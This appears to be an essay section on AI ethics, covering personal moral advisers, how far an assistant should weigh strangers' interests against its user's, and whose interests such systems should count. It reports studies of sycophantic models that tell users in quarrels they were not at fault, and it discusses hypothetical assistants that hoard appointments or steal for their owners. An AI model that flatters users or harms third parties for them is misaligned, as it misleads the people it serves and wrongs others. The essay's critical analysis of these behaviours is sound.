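Liu and colleagues doubt that people would respond this way. They cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI system's judgment when it matched their existing moral and political views. If the adviser learned from which advice she accepted, it could end up telling her what she already thought. Designers could partly prevent this by letting only her change her recorded standards. She could still ignore the advice, but the adviser would keep applying a principle until she explicitly rejected it.

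A machine that repeats a person's mistakes is less objectionable when the decision belongs to that person. If a patient wanted to refuse treatment for a reason her doctors thought foolish, a predictor that said she would accept it would have failed. Repeating the surgeon's mistakes is more objectionable, because his authority exists for his patients' benefit.

### Would people lose their moral skills?

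O'Neill and colleagues imagine Flora, who wants to eat less meat but whose grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Her adviser tells her to eat it. Even if this is right, obeying won't make her any better at handling similar dinners unless she sees that refusing would hurt her grandmother.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare this to drivers who rely on satellite navigation and lose their sense of direction. They argue that advisers should prompt people to think instead of telling them what to do. Flora's adviser could ask how her grandmother would feel if Flora refused. Giving reasons with a verdict might not be enough, because people who entered their own values may assume they already understand the advice and stop thinking about it.

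The comparison with navigation makes the worry plausible, but it isn't direct evidence about moral skill. Questions also take time, and a surgeon with a few minutes to choose a patient may need a direct answer. He would still have to make his own choice if he recorded it before seeing the model's, and he could discuss any disagreements with colleagues during the day. The objection hardly applies to a patient in a coma, though her relatives might stop asking themselves what she would have wanted.

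### What if the person would have changed her mind?

Liu and colleagues argue that people's values shift with time and experience, sometimes suddenly, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. An adviser that relied on last year's answers could give outdated advice before the user realised her values had changed. She could correct the adviser later, but a patient who has lost the ability to make decisions could not.

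A young man might always have said that he wouldn't want to live if he lost his legs. Yet some people with devastating injuries, even paralysis of all four limbs, report a better quality of life a year after the injury than before it (interview in the Harvard Gazette, 2025). A model that had learned the young man's views perfectly might lead doctors to let him die, although he would have been glad to live.

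Earp and colleagues reply that a model could be more up to date than the alternatives. It could include what he wrote last month, while a living will may be many years old. This helps if his views changed before the accident, but no earlier data can include what he would have learned by living with the injury. They credit two of their commentators with another suggestion, which is to have the model draft a living will for a person to correct while he still can. He could then read about how other people had coped with such injuries and say whether this changed his wishes.

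If he hasn't done that and is likely to recover the ability to decide, doctors have a strong reason to treat him now and ask him later, because he can still refuse further treatment then, but nobody can reverse his death. Treating him could be paternalistic if he had made an informed refusal, so his reasons matter. His remark about his legs was partly a prediction of how miserable he would be, which could be wrong. Someone who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds isn't predicting how happy she will be, so the fact that many patients adapt gives her doctors no reason to override her refusal.

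## Should a machine that serves one person weigh everyone else's interests?

An assistant that faithfully follows its user can make other people worse off. Suppose a kidney patient asks her assistant for the earliest possible transplant assessment. It could book the next free appointment, or watch the clinic's website constantly and take a cancelled appointment before anyone else notices it. It could also reserve five appointments, keep the best one, and cancel the other four too late for other patients to use them. She is entitled to decide about her own care, but that doesn't settle how much the assistant may disadvantage other patients.

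### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call an AI system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to anyone else. A system is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The two can differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and don't get compensation. Here are some invented figures for the patient's assistant, in days of waiting:

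| What the assistant does | Days the user gains | Days other patients lose | Total if all days count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the next free appointment | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes a cancelled appointment | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Reserves five and drops four | 18 | 15 | 3 |

If the user cares only about speed, a directly aligned assistant reserves five appointments. An assistant that counts everyone's days equally takes the cancelled appointment, although this delays other patients by four days. Korinek and Balwit stress that social alignment requires giving each externality its proper weight, not removing every one.

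The same behaviour can be a failure of direct or social alignment, depending on what the operator wanted. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system wasn't directly aligned, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, it is a failure of social alignment. Similarly, many patients would be ashamed to learn that their assistant had wasted four appointments, and an assistant that understood them better wouldn't have wasted them.

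A perfectly altruistic user would close the gap between the two kinds of alignment. But Korinek and Balwit warn that if she was wrong about what society wanted, she would in effect be a dictator. They also accept that societies disagree about many choices, so in practice they count a system as violating social alignment only when it goes against a ranking that people generally agree on. By that standard, wasting four appointments is probably a violation. People might disagree about taking the cancelled appointment, in which case the standard would neither require nor forbid it.

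### Russell's loyal and impartial robots

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a household robot should neither serve only its owner nor treat everyone alike. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, a critical review by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes much of the argument. Russell imagines a woman, Harriet, who owns a robot, Robbie. If Robbie's only aim is to satisfy Harriet's preferences, and she doesn't care about other people, it might steal from online bank accounts for her. Holding her legally liable wouldn't help, because Robbie would then steal in ways that nobody could detect. Even within the law, it would find "innumerable ways to benefit Harriet at the expense of others", such as cutting in line. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, because they either understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't ingenious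 enough to find the loopholes.

If Robbie instead gives everyone's preferences equal weight, it could tell Harriet to make her own dinner when she comes home hungry, because people elsewhere need its help more urgently. Russell thinks nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would make one. He suggests that Robbie should have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid, and that society might compensate her when it wants Robbie to help others. But if loyalty depended on price, rich owners could pay for robots that would do more harm to strangers on their behalf.

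Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal for her. This is true in principle, but the size of the weight matters. Suppose the patient's assistant counts a stranger's day as *w* of hers. Reserving five appointments beats taking the cancelled one only if

$$18-15w>16-4w,$$

which means that *w* is less than 2/11, or about 0.18. An assistant that gave strangers a fifth of her weight would already leave the other appointments alone. Equal weights wouldn't rule out theft either, because a poor owner may need the money more than the person Robbie takes it from.

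A flat ban on stealing seems more promising than any weight on other people's interests. Robbie could then favour Harriet within the rules, as a human employee does, without having to leave whenever a stranger needs help more. One comment below Hanson's review objects that penalising harm to others is the same as greatly rewarding help to them. Another replies that a machine could start from the status quo and count making a stranger worse off more heavily against an action than failing to help. The reply seems right, but it depends heavily on what counts as the status quo. Taking the cancelled appointment harms the next patient if that patient already had a claim to it; otherwise, the assistant has only failed to help.

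Hanson also argues that Robbie would struggle to cheat if most people had robots, because the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them. Smart robot servants would then cause no more cheating than smart human ones. This might work for queues and bank accounts, but it works less well for harms spread thinly over many people, or for people who have no robot. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% per mile depending on their programming. No single neighbour loses enough from one wasteful car to make a complaint worthwhile, and future generations have no robots to object for them.

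### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known formal argument for adding up everyone's interests is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He wrote about preferences, but the mathematics is the same if a person's utility measures how good something is for them. The theorem ranks prospects, which are outcomes or gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. It has three conditions:

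- For each person, the ranking of prospects from better to worse follows the standard axioms of expected utility. A number $u_i$ can then represent how good each prospect is for person *i*, and the number for a gamble is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall follows the same axioms, and *W* represents it.
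- If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

Harsanyi proved that overall value must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,u_i(x)+b$$

The argument starts from the last condition, which means that *W* can depend only on how good a prospect is for each person. If a fair coin decides between *x* and *y*, the gamble's value for each person is halfway between the values of *x* and *y*, and so is its overall value. The same reasoning works for any other probability, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this.

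Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights $a_i$. If we also assume that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights must be positive. Robbie then couldn't ignore strangers, but it could still give Harriet's good a thousand times as much weight as anyone else's. The theorem therefore supports adding up people's good, but not weighting it equally. Equal weights need a separate moral premise, such as that everyone's good matters equally.

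Even with that premise, someone has to compare one person's gain with another's. Suppose a kidney would take Ada from 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from the worst outcome for her to the best, and take Ben from 0.3 to 0.7 on his own scale. If the two scales are equal, Ada gains more. But if the distance from worst to best is twice as great for Ben, his gain is 0.8 in Ada's units, compared with her 0.6. The theorem doesn't determine which comparison is right. A hospital could measure both gains in years of healthy life, but using that measure would be a moral choice.

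Some people also reject Harsanyi's conditions. If Ada and Ben would gain equally, an equally weighted sum ranks giving Ada the kidney outright as high as tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that fair treatment is itself good for Ben. Korinek and Balwit also mention a rule that maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. It isn't a weighted sum, so anyone who prefers it must reject one of the conditions.

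### Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

Surveys about self-driving cars test something close to Russell's prediction that nobody would buy an impartial robot. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* reports six such surveys, with 1,928 participants in total. In one, 76% thought it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval was only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

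People wanted others, rather than themselves, to have cars that would sacrifice passengers to protect pedestrians, and they disapproved of a law requiring such cars. Participants' median rating of how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car, on a scale up to 100, was 59 without the law and 21 with it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*, the researchers call this a social dilemma in which everyone is tempted to free-ride, because each buyer is safest if everyone else's car protects pedestrians and their own protects them.

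The researchers warn that a law requiring sacrifice could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year if everybody used them, and the law would prevent 20 more. If the law put off even one buyer in 500, the resulting deaths would cancel its benefit. A government that counted everyone's interests equally might then allow cars that favour their passengers. But the participants in 2015 were only imagining buying a car, and people may care less about a rare dilemma once they are used to the cars. The median of 21 also suggests reluctance rather than the complete refusal that Russell predicts.

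### AI systems that side with their users

People now ask AI systems about their quarrels with partners, relatives and friends, and the other person usually isn't there to answer. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

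The researchers then ran three experiments to see how such advice affects people. Participants got either agreeable or critical advice, then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The percentages compare agreeable advice with critical advice:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like adviser | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
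| Imagined conflict, with an adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict of their own | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chats, these differences were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after agreeable advice. Participants still rated the agreeable advice as better and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeable system again.

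The comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement alone. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical system in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say people often took neutral replies as approval.

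*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares an agreeable AI system with a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable system didn't make users blame the other person more than the neutral one did, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. In the main study, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks, users of the agreeable system ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging systems, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

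That choice is understandable, but the other person in the quarrel has no part in it. If developers train models on users' ratings, an apology that person never receives is an externality, because it doesn't lower any rating. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, found signs of this in data that developers use for training. Among responses to advice questions, those that validated the user's feelings or perspective made up 38% of the ones raters preferred and 33% of the ones they rejected. The gap is small, but training can repeat it over many examples.

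Warning users doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an agreeable system. Some saw a banner warning that the system might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the system slightly less, but the banner didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

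Agreeable systems may do less harm on other subjects. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary language model used sycophantic language, yet its advice tended to improve people's judgment and bring their choices closer together. With a more sycophantic version, people's choices still converged, but less. According to the study, the effects could be worse where people's identities are at stake, as in politics or conflicts between groups. Personal quarrels might be similar, since they often involve how people see themselves.

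### Is the forum's verdict a fair standard?

The 51% figure is excessive only if the forum was right about the posters. The human rate of siding with these posters was 0% only because Cheng and colleagues took each verdict from the top comment and selected posts where that comment went against the poster. If 30% of commenters disagreed with the top comment, a commenter picked at random would side with the poster 30% of the time, which would be a fairer comparison for the 51%. Cheng and colleagues accept that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, but report that their results held up when they used online workers' judgments instead.

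Asking more people wouldn't settle whether a machine should agree with them. In 1959, a Swiss woman might have asked a forum of Swiss men whether she was wrong to argue with her husband about votes for women. They might well have said yes, and a model that supported her would have counted as too agreeable. If the machine's job is to help her apply her own moral judgment, disagreeing with the majority isn't a mistake in itself. The forum's verdict is more useful as evidence that she may have overlooked something, especially if the commenters explain what.

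*ELEPHANT* includes a test that depends less on the crowd. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. They then gave both versions to 11 models. In 48% of cases, on average, the models told both narrators that they weren't in the wrong. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 22%. Many of these answers seem to have depended on who was asking, whatever the right verdict was.

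The test has weaknesses. Alexis Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the more faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it was still substantial. The models could also answer only that the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong. A model that blamed neither person would therefore have cleared both narrators, which can be a consistent judgment if the conflict was a misunderstanding.

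Another approach is to ask whether the machine claimed more than it could know. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's AI model what to do in their lives. An automatic classifier checked whether the model was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly, and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. A common failure was agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic then trained a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on invented relationship conversations, and it was sycophantic on relationship questions half as often as its predecessor. Other changes to the model may have contributed to the drop, and the company was grading its own product with the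 same kind of system.

This standard still involves moral choices, such as how much praise someone's conduct merits, but it doesn't treat every departure from popular opinion as flattery. It also applies to criticism. If the model has only part of the story, telling the user that she was definitely in the wrong would be just as overconfident.

### Lawyers, doctors and friends

People also value advisers who take their side. A defence lawyer argues for her client and leaves the prosecution to someone else. A doctor tries to get the best treatment for the patient in front of him, and people expect a friend to give their troubles more attention than a stranger's. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he stops to check that morality permits him to prefer her.

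Friendship is a doubtful model for a machine, because its value seems to depend partly on being mutual. Lawyers and doctors are better models, since their partiality can benefit everyone. A court hears better arguments when each side has a lawyer looking for them, and patients tell more to doctors they trust. For similar reasons, a society that counted everyone's interests equally might still want people to have loyal assistants.

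These roles also have limits. A lawyer can't invent evidence, and a judge hears the other side. A doctor may press for his patient to join the transplant list, but he shouldn't favour her when his job is to allocate kidneys among everyone on it. Even friends usually have to live with the other people in a quarrel. *ELEPHANT* points out that a friend might weigh loyalty against the effects on others in the community, while language models lack the social ties that hold human confidants to account. An assistant that hears only one side of a conflict therefore has more reason than a lawyer in court to raise the other side itself.

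Taking someone's side doesn't require telling her she is right. A good lawyer warns a client when the case is weak, because the client will be worse off if she finds out in court. A user who wants to hear that he did nothing wrong may be better off apologising before he loses a friend. A machine that flatters him puts his preference ahead of his interests, so it isn't loyal to him in the way a good lawyer is to a client.

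The difference matters most when both people in a quarrel consult the same model. A law firm normally can't represent both sides of a lawsuit, but one AI model may advise both a husband and his wife. It could reasonably help each of them prepare for a difficult conversation and express their concerns as well as possible. It shouldn't tell each of them that the other is entirely to blame, since the two statements can't both be true. The model can try to advance the interests of whichever spouse it is advising and still judge who was in the wrong by the same standards.

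The patient's assistant could work in a similar way. It could look for early appointments, help her explain how dialysis affects her life, and tell her frankly if her medical case is weak. It shouldn't exaggerate her symptoms to the clinic or reserve appointments she won't use. Whether it should take the cancelled appointment is harder to say, because another patient might need it more and the assistant has no way to find out. The clinic knows who is waiting, so it could offer cancelled appointments to the most urgent patients first. She would then gain nothing by having her assistant watch the website all night.

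## Whose interests count as human interests?

It is hard to list everyone whose interests a kidney allocation system should count. A baby, a tourist who falls ill, or someone who hasn't been born yet may need a kidney. A dead donor may have left instructions. Surgeons have begun to transplant kidneys from genetically modified pigs, and the pigs arguably have interests too.

### Having a say and having one's interests counted

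Someone has a say if the machine takes her moral judgment or preference into account, but her interests can count even if she has no say. A baby who needs a kidney has interests, because a transplant might save her life, but she has no view about who should get the next kidney. The same is true of people who don't exist yet, and of an adult with a cognitive disability so severe that he can't understand the question.

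People can also have a say in a decision that isn't meant to serve their interests. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), the political philosopher Laura Valentini gives the example of a university committee hiring a lecturer. The candidates have the most at stake, but they don't vote. The committee should treat them fairly but shouldn't choose whoever needs the job most, because the purpose of hiring is good teaching and research.

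A machine that learns only from people's answers will protect the baby only as much as the people who answer care about babies. Most do, so she may be fine. The man with the disability could be less protected, because people who have never met anyone like him may assume that his life is hardly worth prolonging. He needs a proxy, someone who speaks for him. A carer who knows what calms and distresses him could describe how he copes with dialysis. Asking her how he would vote would make little sense, since he has never had an opinion about kidney policy.

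### The boundary problem

Political philosophers ask a similar question about elections. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Gustaf Arrhenius discusses who should take part in which decisions. When Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges, only residents of the city could vote, although many people commuted in from the suburbs.

The all-affected rule says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it, and perhaps that people with more at stake should have more. The all-subjected rule says that everyone whom a law or policy governs should have a say in it. A commuter who had to pay Stockholm's congestion charge would qualify under both. A suburban shopkeeper who never drove into the city but gained customers from the charge would qualify only under the all-affected rule. For a kidney allocation system, the all-subjected rule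 most obviously includes the patients on the waiting list. The all-affected rule adds their families and nearly everyone else, since almost anyone might need a kidney later.

The all-subjected rule may not be narrower, even though it seems to be. Arrhenius points out that Sweden's seat belt law applies to him even if he never travels by car, because he could face prosecution if he rode without a seat belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, because anyone who went there and broke it could face prosecution. Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), adds that many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for terrorism or for counterfeiting their currency, wherever the crime happens. He concludes that both rules would give many foreigners a vote.

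Goodin thinks it once made sense for electorates to be local, because people mostly affected their neighbours. Now that they often affect people far away, he proposes an extra level of government for matters that cross borders, with a vote for everyone affected. Each person could have one vote if this government dealt with many issues, since people with little at stake in one would have more at stake in another. Equal votes might not work for a body with a single task, such as a school board, whose voters might need votes of different weights. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a vote's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects the voter.

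A kidney allocation system also has a single task, so by this reasoning a patient on dialysis should have more influence over its rules than a healthy taxpayer. Goodin warns that people would exaggerate how much they had at stake if asked, but the hospital could use medical records instead.

Valentini rejects both rules as general answers. She uses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote. Arrhenius replies that the all-affected rule doesn't require giving everyone a vote. It can give the woman the final decision and the men only a chance to plead their case, because choosing whom to marry is such a basic interest of hers.

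This reply saves the rule but makes it less useful. If we adjust what counts as "relevantly affected" until we get the answers we already accept, the rule can't help a designer who doesn't know whom to include. Valentini would instead ask what the decision is for and which arrangements are feasible. That seems to work better for allocating kidneys. Two patients who could receive the same kidney shouldn't vote on which of them gets it, though nobody has more at stake. But patients as a group can reasonably help write the policy, because they know what waiting is like and have to live under it.

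### Why a vote can't decide who votes

The hospital might try to avoid the problem by voting on who should vote. Suppose Stockholm had done this with 100 residents and 80 commuters. Sixty residents want to keep the commuters out, 40 want to let them in, and all the commuters want to take part. The commuters are excluded by 60 to 40 if only residents vote, but included by 120 to 60 if everyone does. Each group of voters confirms its own membership, so the results can't show which group was the right one.

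The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded from this kind of regress that democratic theory can't say who belongs to the people. Arrhenius replies that we can address the question without voting, by investigating whom a decision affects and arguing about which effects matter, just as utilitarians argue about what well-being is. This stops the regress, but a designer who wants to follow society then has to argue for her choice of voters. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests that 15 people picked at random could choose the founders who would draw up a constitution, but someone would still have to decide whose names went into the draw.

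### Children and people with cruel preferences

According to Seth Baum, about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections exclude them because they supposedly can't make reasoned judgments about whom to vote for. Leaving them out may be unfair, and it can change the result. For example, Baum says young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, which could matter for a chatbot or a robot that enforces good behaviour in public.

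Baum suggests that excluding children may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But in an ordinary poll, a couple with four children has the same two votes as a couple with none. Parents could cast an extra vote for each child, though many would probably just repeat their own opinions. It would be more useful to ask the parents of a child on dialysis how the treatment affects the child's sleep, schooling and friendships, and to ask the child's nurse as well, in case the parents' own interests bias their answers.

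The argument about reasoned judgment is convincing when applied to a three-year-old, but less so when applied to a 14-year-old who has spent two years on dialysis and knows more about the treatment than most adults. Arrhenius asks whether the same age limit suits every decision. A hospital could interview its teenage patients without giving them a vote in national elections.

Some people can speak for themselves but want others to suffer. Baum asks whether a machine should learn its ethics from murderers, who might train cars to drive dangerously. Their influence could harm other people, but excluding them requires somebody to decide who is too cruel to count. Baum notes that ideas about madness have changed dramatically over time, so our own may be wrong too. A designer who could exclude cruel people might also judge her opponents cruel and exclude them.

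It seems better to exclude malicious preferences than to exclude the people who have them. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's good, took this view of sadism, envy and malice. We can't rely on kinder people's preferences to outweigh these. If a thousand people each gain one unit of pleasure from watching a man suffer, and he loses 500, the total is higher if he suffers. Counting interests instead of preferences doesn't solve this if pleasure is good for people however they get it.

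Designers would still have to decide which preferences are cruel. Someone who wants a violent criminal to go without a kidney may be vindictive or may sincerely think that is fair. But people who lose their say needn't lose everything else. In Britain, the National Health Service treats convicted prisoners even though they can't vote. A doctor or lawyer could make the medical case for a prisoner who needs a kidney, even if the hospital ignored his views on who deserves one.

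### Foreigners, the dead and future people

The case for including foreigners is clearest when a decision puts them in danger. Arrhenius describes Barsebäck, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of it, but the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over Sweden's decisions about where to build it, how to run it, or when to close it.

The main argument against including everyone is that it is often impractical. Valentini was an Italian living in Britain in 2016 and couldn't vote in either the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American election probably affected her more, but she resented her exclusion from the referendum more. She explains this partly by the fact that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the American president would be unworkable.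 European residents had also moved to Britain on terms that the referendum put at risk.

This objection is weaker for a chatbot with users all over the world, since a company can survey people in many countries without organising a world election. When nobody can ask foreigners directly, an institution can represent them. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement, while people in Great Britain had only their government to represent them. A hospital deciding whether to put citizens first could ask a charity for migrants to speak for people from abroad. The charity might remind the other participants that they are foreigners too when they travel.

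Hospitals already follow dead people's instructions about organ donation, so including the dead is less strange than it may seem. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) explains the main argument that the dead have interests. If a man's friends ridicule him behind his back, his life seems to go worse even if he never finds out. If something can be bad for him without affecting his experience, perhaps an event after his death can be too. This fits the theory that well-being consists in getting what we want, which implies that burying a man who wanted to be cremated is bad for him.

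Hedonists deny that the dead can be harmed, because they think only pleasure and pain are ultimately good or bad for us, and the dead feel neither. Others object that once someone has died, nobody is left to be harmed. Some defenders reply that the harm is to the person as he was when alive. Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, argues that the dead can be harmed, so the all-affected principle entails including them. A hospital doesn't have to settle this before it respects a patient's refusal to donate his organs after death, because, as Heathwood points out, taking them might violate his rights or break a promise even if it didn't harm him.

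But the dead shouldn't have a say in everything. Many of the Swiss men who voted against women's suffrage in 1959 have since died, and every election in which women vote goes against those men's wishes. That is no reason to stop women from voting. A donor's wishes about his own body should count for much more than his opinions about how other people should live. His proxy can be a donor register, a will, or a relative who reports what he said.

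Keeping a record of dead people's views, and continuing to count them, would also make murder a less effective way to change the machine's values. Baum warns that if a machine is designed to follow everyone currently alive, people could manipulate it by killing those who disagree.

Future people may vastly outnumber us, and surveys tend to find that people care less about later generations than about themselves. Baum concludes that a machine that gives standing only to the present generation could do an extreme injustice to later ones, for example by letting us use up resources and leave them the pollution.

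Tännsjö argues that the all-affected rule doesn't require us to include people who will live several generations from now. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a major policy changes who marries whom and when they conceive their children, so after about three centuries nobody alive would have been born had we chosen a different policy. If we bury nuclear waste carelessly, the people who suffer from it centuries later would not have existed had we been careful. As long as their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Tännsjö still thinks the carelessness would be wrong, but he would explain why without claiming that it harms anyone in particular.

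This argument is weak when applied to a kidney policy over the next 20 years, since most of the people the policy will affect are already alive. Even over centuries, a designer could have a machine compare how well people's lives would go under each policy, whoever those people turned out to be. She would then have to decide whether a larger population counts as better, which she can't settle with the all-affected rule.

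Some philosophers have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Tännsjö objects that future people couldn't hold these representatives responsible. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef*, from the March 2026 launch of a European strategy on fairness between generations, cited Finland's permanent parliamentary Committee for the Future. The committee's members answer to present voters, so they may hesitate to ask for large sacrifices. But if representatives had a vote for every future person, they could outvote everyone alive. Giving them the power to delay decisions and demand an explanation might be a reasonable compromise.

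### Do human interests include concern for others?

Suppose Ada and Ben need the same kidney and would benefit equally. Ada has ten close friends who want her to get it, and Ben has none. If the machine counts the friends' wishes as part of their interests, it counts Ada's good eleven times and Ben's once. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to counting people's preferences about other people's lives. Arrhenius adds that even if what you read disgusts me enough to damage my well-being, I shouldn't get any power over it.

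A designer could therefore count only how people's own lives go. The friends' grief would still count, because it happens to them, but their wish for Ada to live would not. This seems fair between Ada and Ben, since the machine already counts their own interests. But it could be disastrous for a pig that somebody is raising for its kidneys, if the machine doesn't count the pig's own interests.

| What the machine counts | How much the pig's suffering matters |
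|---|---|
| How people's own lives go | Not at all, unless it affects somebody's life |
| How people's own lives go, and their concern for others | As much as people care about it |
| The pig's own interests as well | As much as it matters to the pig, even if nobody cares |

Baum quotes a principle from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine would protect the pig only as much as people wanted it to. Coherent extrapolated volition also starts from human wishes, but from those people would have if they knew more, and they might then care more about pigs.

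The best argument for counting animals directly is that human concern is unreliable. People may care about a pet but never think about the pigs in a factory farm. Baum points out that robots already manage livestock in some places and could make the animals' lives worse by replacing farmhands who feel some empathy. If the robots learned from the animals as well as the managers, they might find ways to treat the animals better without producing less meat.

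One argument against counting animals' interests is that people could lose a lot. Baum imagines robots concluding that they should set the livestock free, and a hospital's machine might refuse to let a pig die for a patient. That would depend on how much weight the machine gives the pig's interests, which it can count without treating them as equal to the patient's. Another difficulty is that animals can't tell us what their interests are. Scientists can observe their behaviour and scan their brains, but Baum warns that interpreting the results requires sweeping assumptions. A vet could probably report pain and stress well enough on an animal's behalf. A designer who counts animals directly should also leave out people's wishes for them, or popular animals will count more than once, as Ada did.

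AI systems might also have interests one day, and unlike pigs, they are easy to copy, a point Baum takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If each copy had a vote, a company could outvote humanity by running ten billion copies of a system trained to share its opinions. Giving one vote to each system instead of each copy would prevent this, but it might be unfair if the copies went on to live separate lives. The copies could be denied a vote just because they would win, but Baum compares this to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. Counting their interests without giving them a vote would help only partly, because the interests of ten billion copies could still outweigh ours. Yampolskiy thinks we shouldn't build systems that merit standing, though Baum points out that this could mean giving up some of the most capable ones.

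### Who gets asked in practice

Designers who collect people's judgments usually reach far fewer groups than any of these principles would include. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of the preference judgments used to train language models come from a very small pool of people, sometimes inside the company. Companies may also say little about who these people are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's reports on its early Gemini models mentioned considering diversity in some of its data work, but didn't make clear whether this included the preference data.

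Public datasets are better documented. Volunteers created OpenAssistant, while PRISM's participants were paid online workers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset whose participants were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries and uses some of their answers to generate training data.

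| Source of judgments | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Over 2.3 million people who chose to visit a website |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,000 volunteers, whose data was 50% English, 20% German and 10% Spanish |
| PRISM | 1,500 English-speaking workers in 75 countries, over 65% of them white and over 40% from the US or UK |
| Community Alignment | About 3,500 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
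| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents, 100 from each of 20 countries |

The United States and Britain have about 5% of the world's population, but their share of PRISM's participants is at least eight times that. Neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected rule would select English-speaking online workers. Survey companies and websites for paid tasks normally recruit only adults, which leaves out the quarter of humanity under 15.

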